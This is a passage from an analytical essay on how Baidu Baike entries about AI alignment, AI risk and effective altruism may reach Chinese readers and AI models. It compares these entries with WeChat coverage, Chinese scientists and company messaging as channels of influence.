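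None of Yang and Roberts's ten categories concerned AI. They chose subjects that the party promotes or discourages, where there was already evidence of censorship. There is no comparable reason to expect Baidu Baike to slant its coverage of alignment unfavourably. An entry on AI governance is more likely to be slanted, because it may discuss surveillance and social control. The result for dissidents may be a better guide to effective altruism. If Baidu Baike has little text on the movement, a model would learn little about it there, and wouldn't necessarily learn negative associations with it.

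A distinctive error would be better evidence that an entry had influenced a model than a correct definition, which the model could have learned from hundreds of places. Suppose an archived entry on superintelligence gives the wrong publication year for Bostrom's book, and no independent source makes the same mistake. If a model repeats that year with web search turned off, it probably learned it from the entry or a copy.

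Foreign developers may now find it harder to collect the entries. On 8 August 2024 Baidu Baike changed its robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated crawlers may visit, to block Google's and Bing's crawlers. South China Morning Post's *Baidu blocks Google, Bing from scraping content amid demand for data* (2024) compared this with a similar step by the forum Reddit a month earlier. The change can't remove anything from models already trained on the site, but if it works as intended, some foreign models may be left with older versions of the entries.

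Chatbots can also look things up while they answer. Baidu sells other developers access to its search engine, and in October 2026 it offered 1,000 queries for 4.9 yuan. Lü points out that this brings Baidu's search into other companies' AI products, whose users may never open Baidu. A page can reach many people this way without gaining visitors. GeekPark reports that AI systems citing the car website Pacific Auto reached 113.8 times as many users as the site did directly. Readers can check whether Baidu Baike's entries reach people this way by asking several Chinese assistants to define AI alignment and seeing which pages they cite.

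### WeChat, scientists and companies

Many Chinese readers first encounter AI risk outside encyclopedias. In a study published in AI Frontiers, Calvin Duff examined Chinese coverage of Western essays. *AI 2027* and *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, each inspired more than 20 pieces, and he thinks the coverage of each probably drew over a million readers in total. Some of the best pieces came from AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), two accounts on the messaging app WeChat with millions of followers each. Discussions of Amodei's essay on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, had almost 280,000 views.

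A million readers is a lot for this subject, but it is only about one for every 800 search engine users in China. Duff also selected articles about particular essays, so his figures can't show where people first came across the idea of dangerous AI. These channels may also bring readers to Baidu Baike as well as compete with it, since someone who finds an unfamiliar term in a WeChat article may well search for it on Baidu.

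Readers can also learn about AI risk from Chinese scientists. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* looks at three of them, including Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models. Most of the remarks it cites were made in Chinese on Chinese platforms, many in speeches to Chinese audiences. The essay argues that such remarks are among the most prominent Chinese views on the subject for laypeople with a moderate interest in AI. This judgement is plausible but not backed by audience figures.

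Companies have also made the word "superintelligence" more familiar. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) summarizes an NBC News report on how the Chinese technology company Alibaba has publicly embraced the idea. People who know the term from Alibaba may think of it as a business goal, and they would then learn something new from an encyclopedia entry that explains the dangers.

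Opinion surveys can show whether people in China worry about AI, but they can't measure Baidu Baike's influence unless they include a question about where people got their information. The wording and sample can also distort the results. Because 安全 means both "safety" and "security", a question about 人工智能安全 could make one person think of stolen data and another of losing control of AI. An online panel may also overrepresent educated people in cities.

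### The case for a large influence and the case for a small one

The entries could have a large influence because an encyclopedia often provides the first definition people see. A WeChat article about *AI 2027* attracts people who already follow AI, while an entry can reach a student or an official who needs to know what 对齐 ("alignment") means and won't look any further. Chatbots could repeat the same definition to people who never visit the site. An entry may also affect a model more when there is little other Chinese text on its subject, which is more likely to be true of effective altruism than of AI safety.

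One reason to think the entries have little influence is that the people whose decisions matter most have little need for them. Duff cites research by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation, on how academics, journalists and company researchers in China follow international debates and bring them into the regulatory process. These people can read the original papers instead.

The entries may also add little to what is available elsewhere. If the alignment entry is a translation of Wikipedia's article, a model trained on both would have learned much the same from Wikipedia's alone. Baidu Baike's influence would then come from whatever its editors changed, left out or got wrong.
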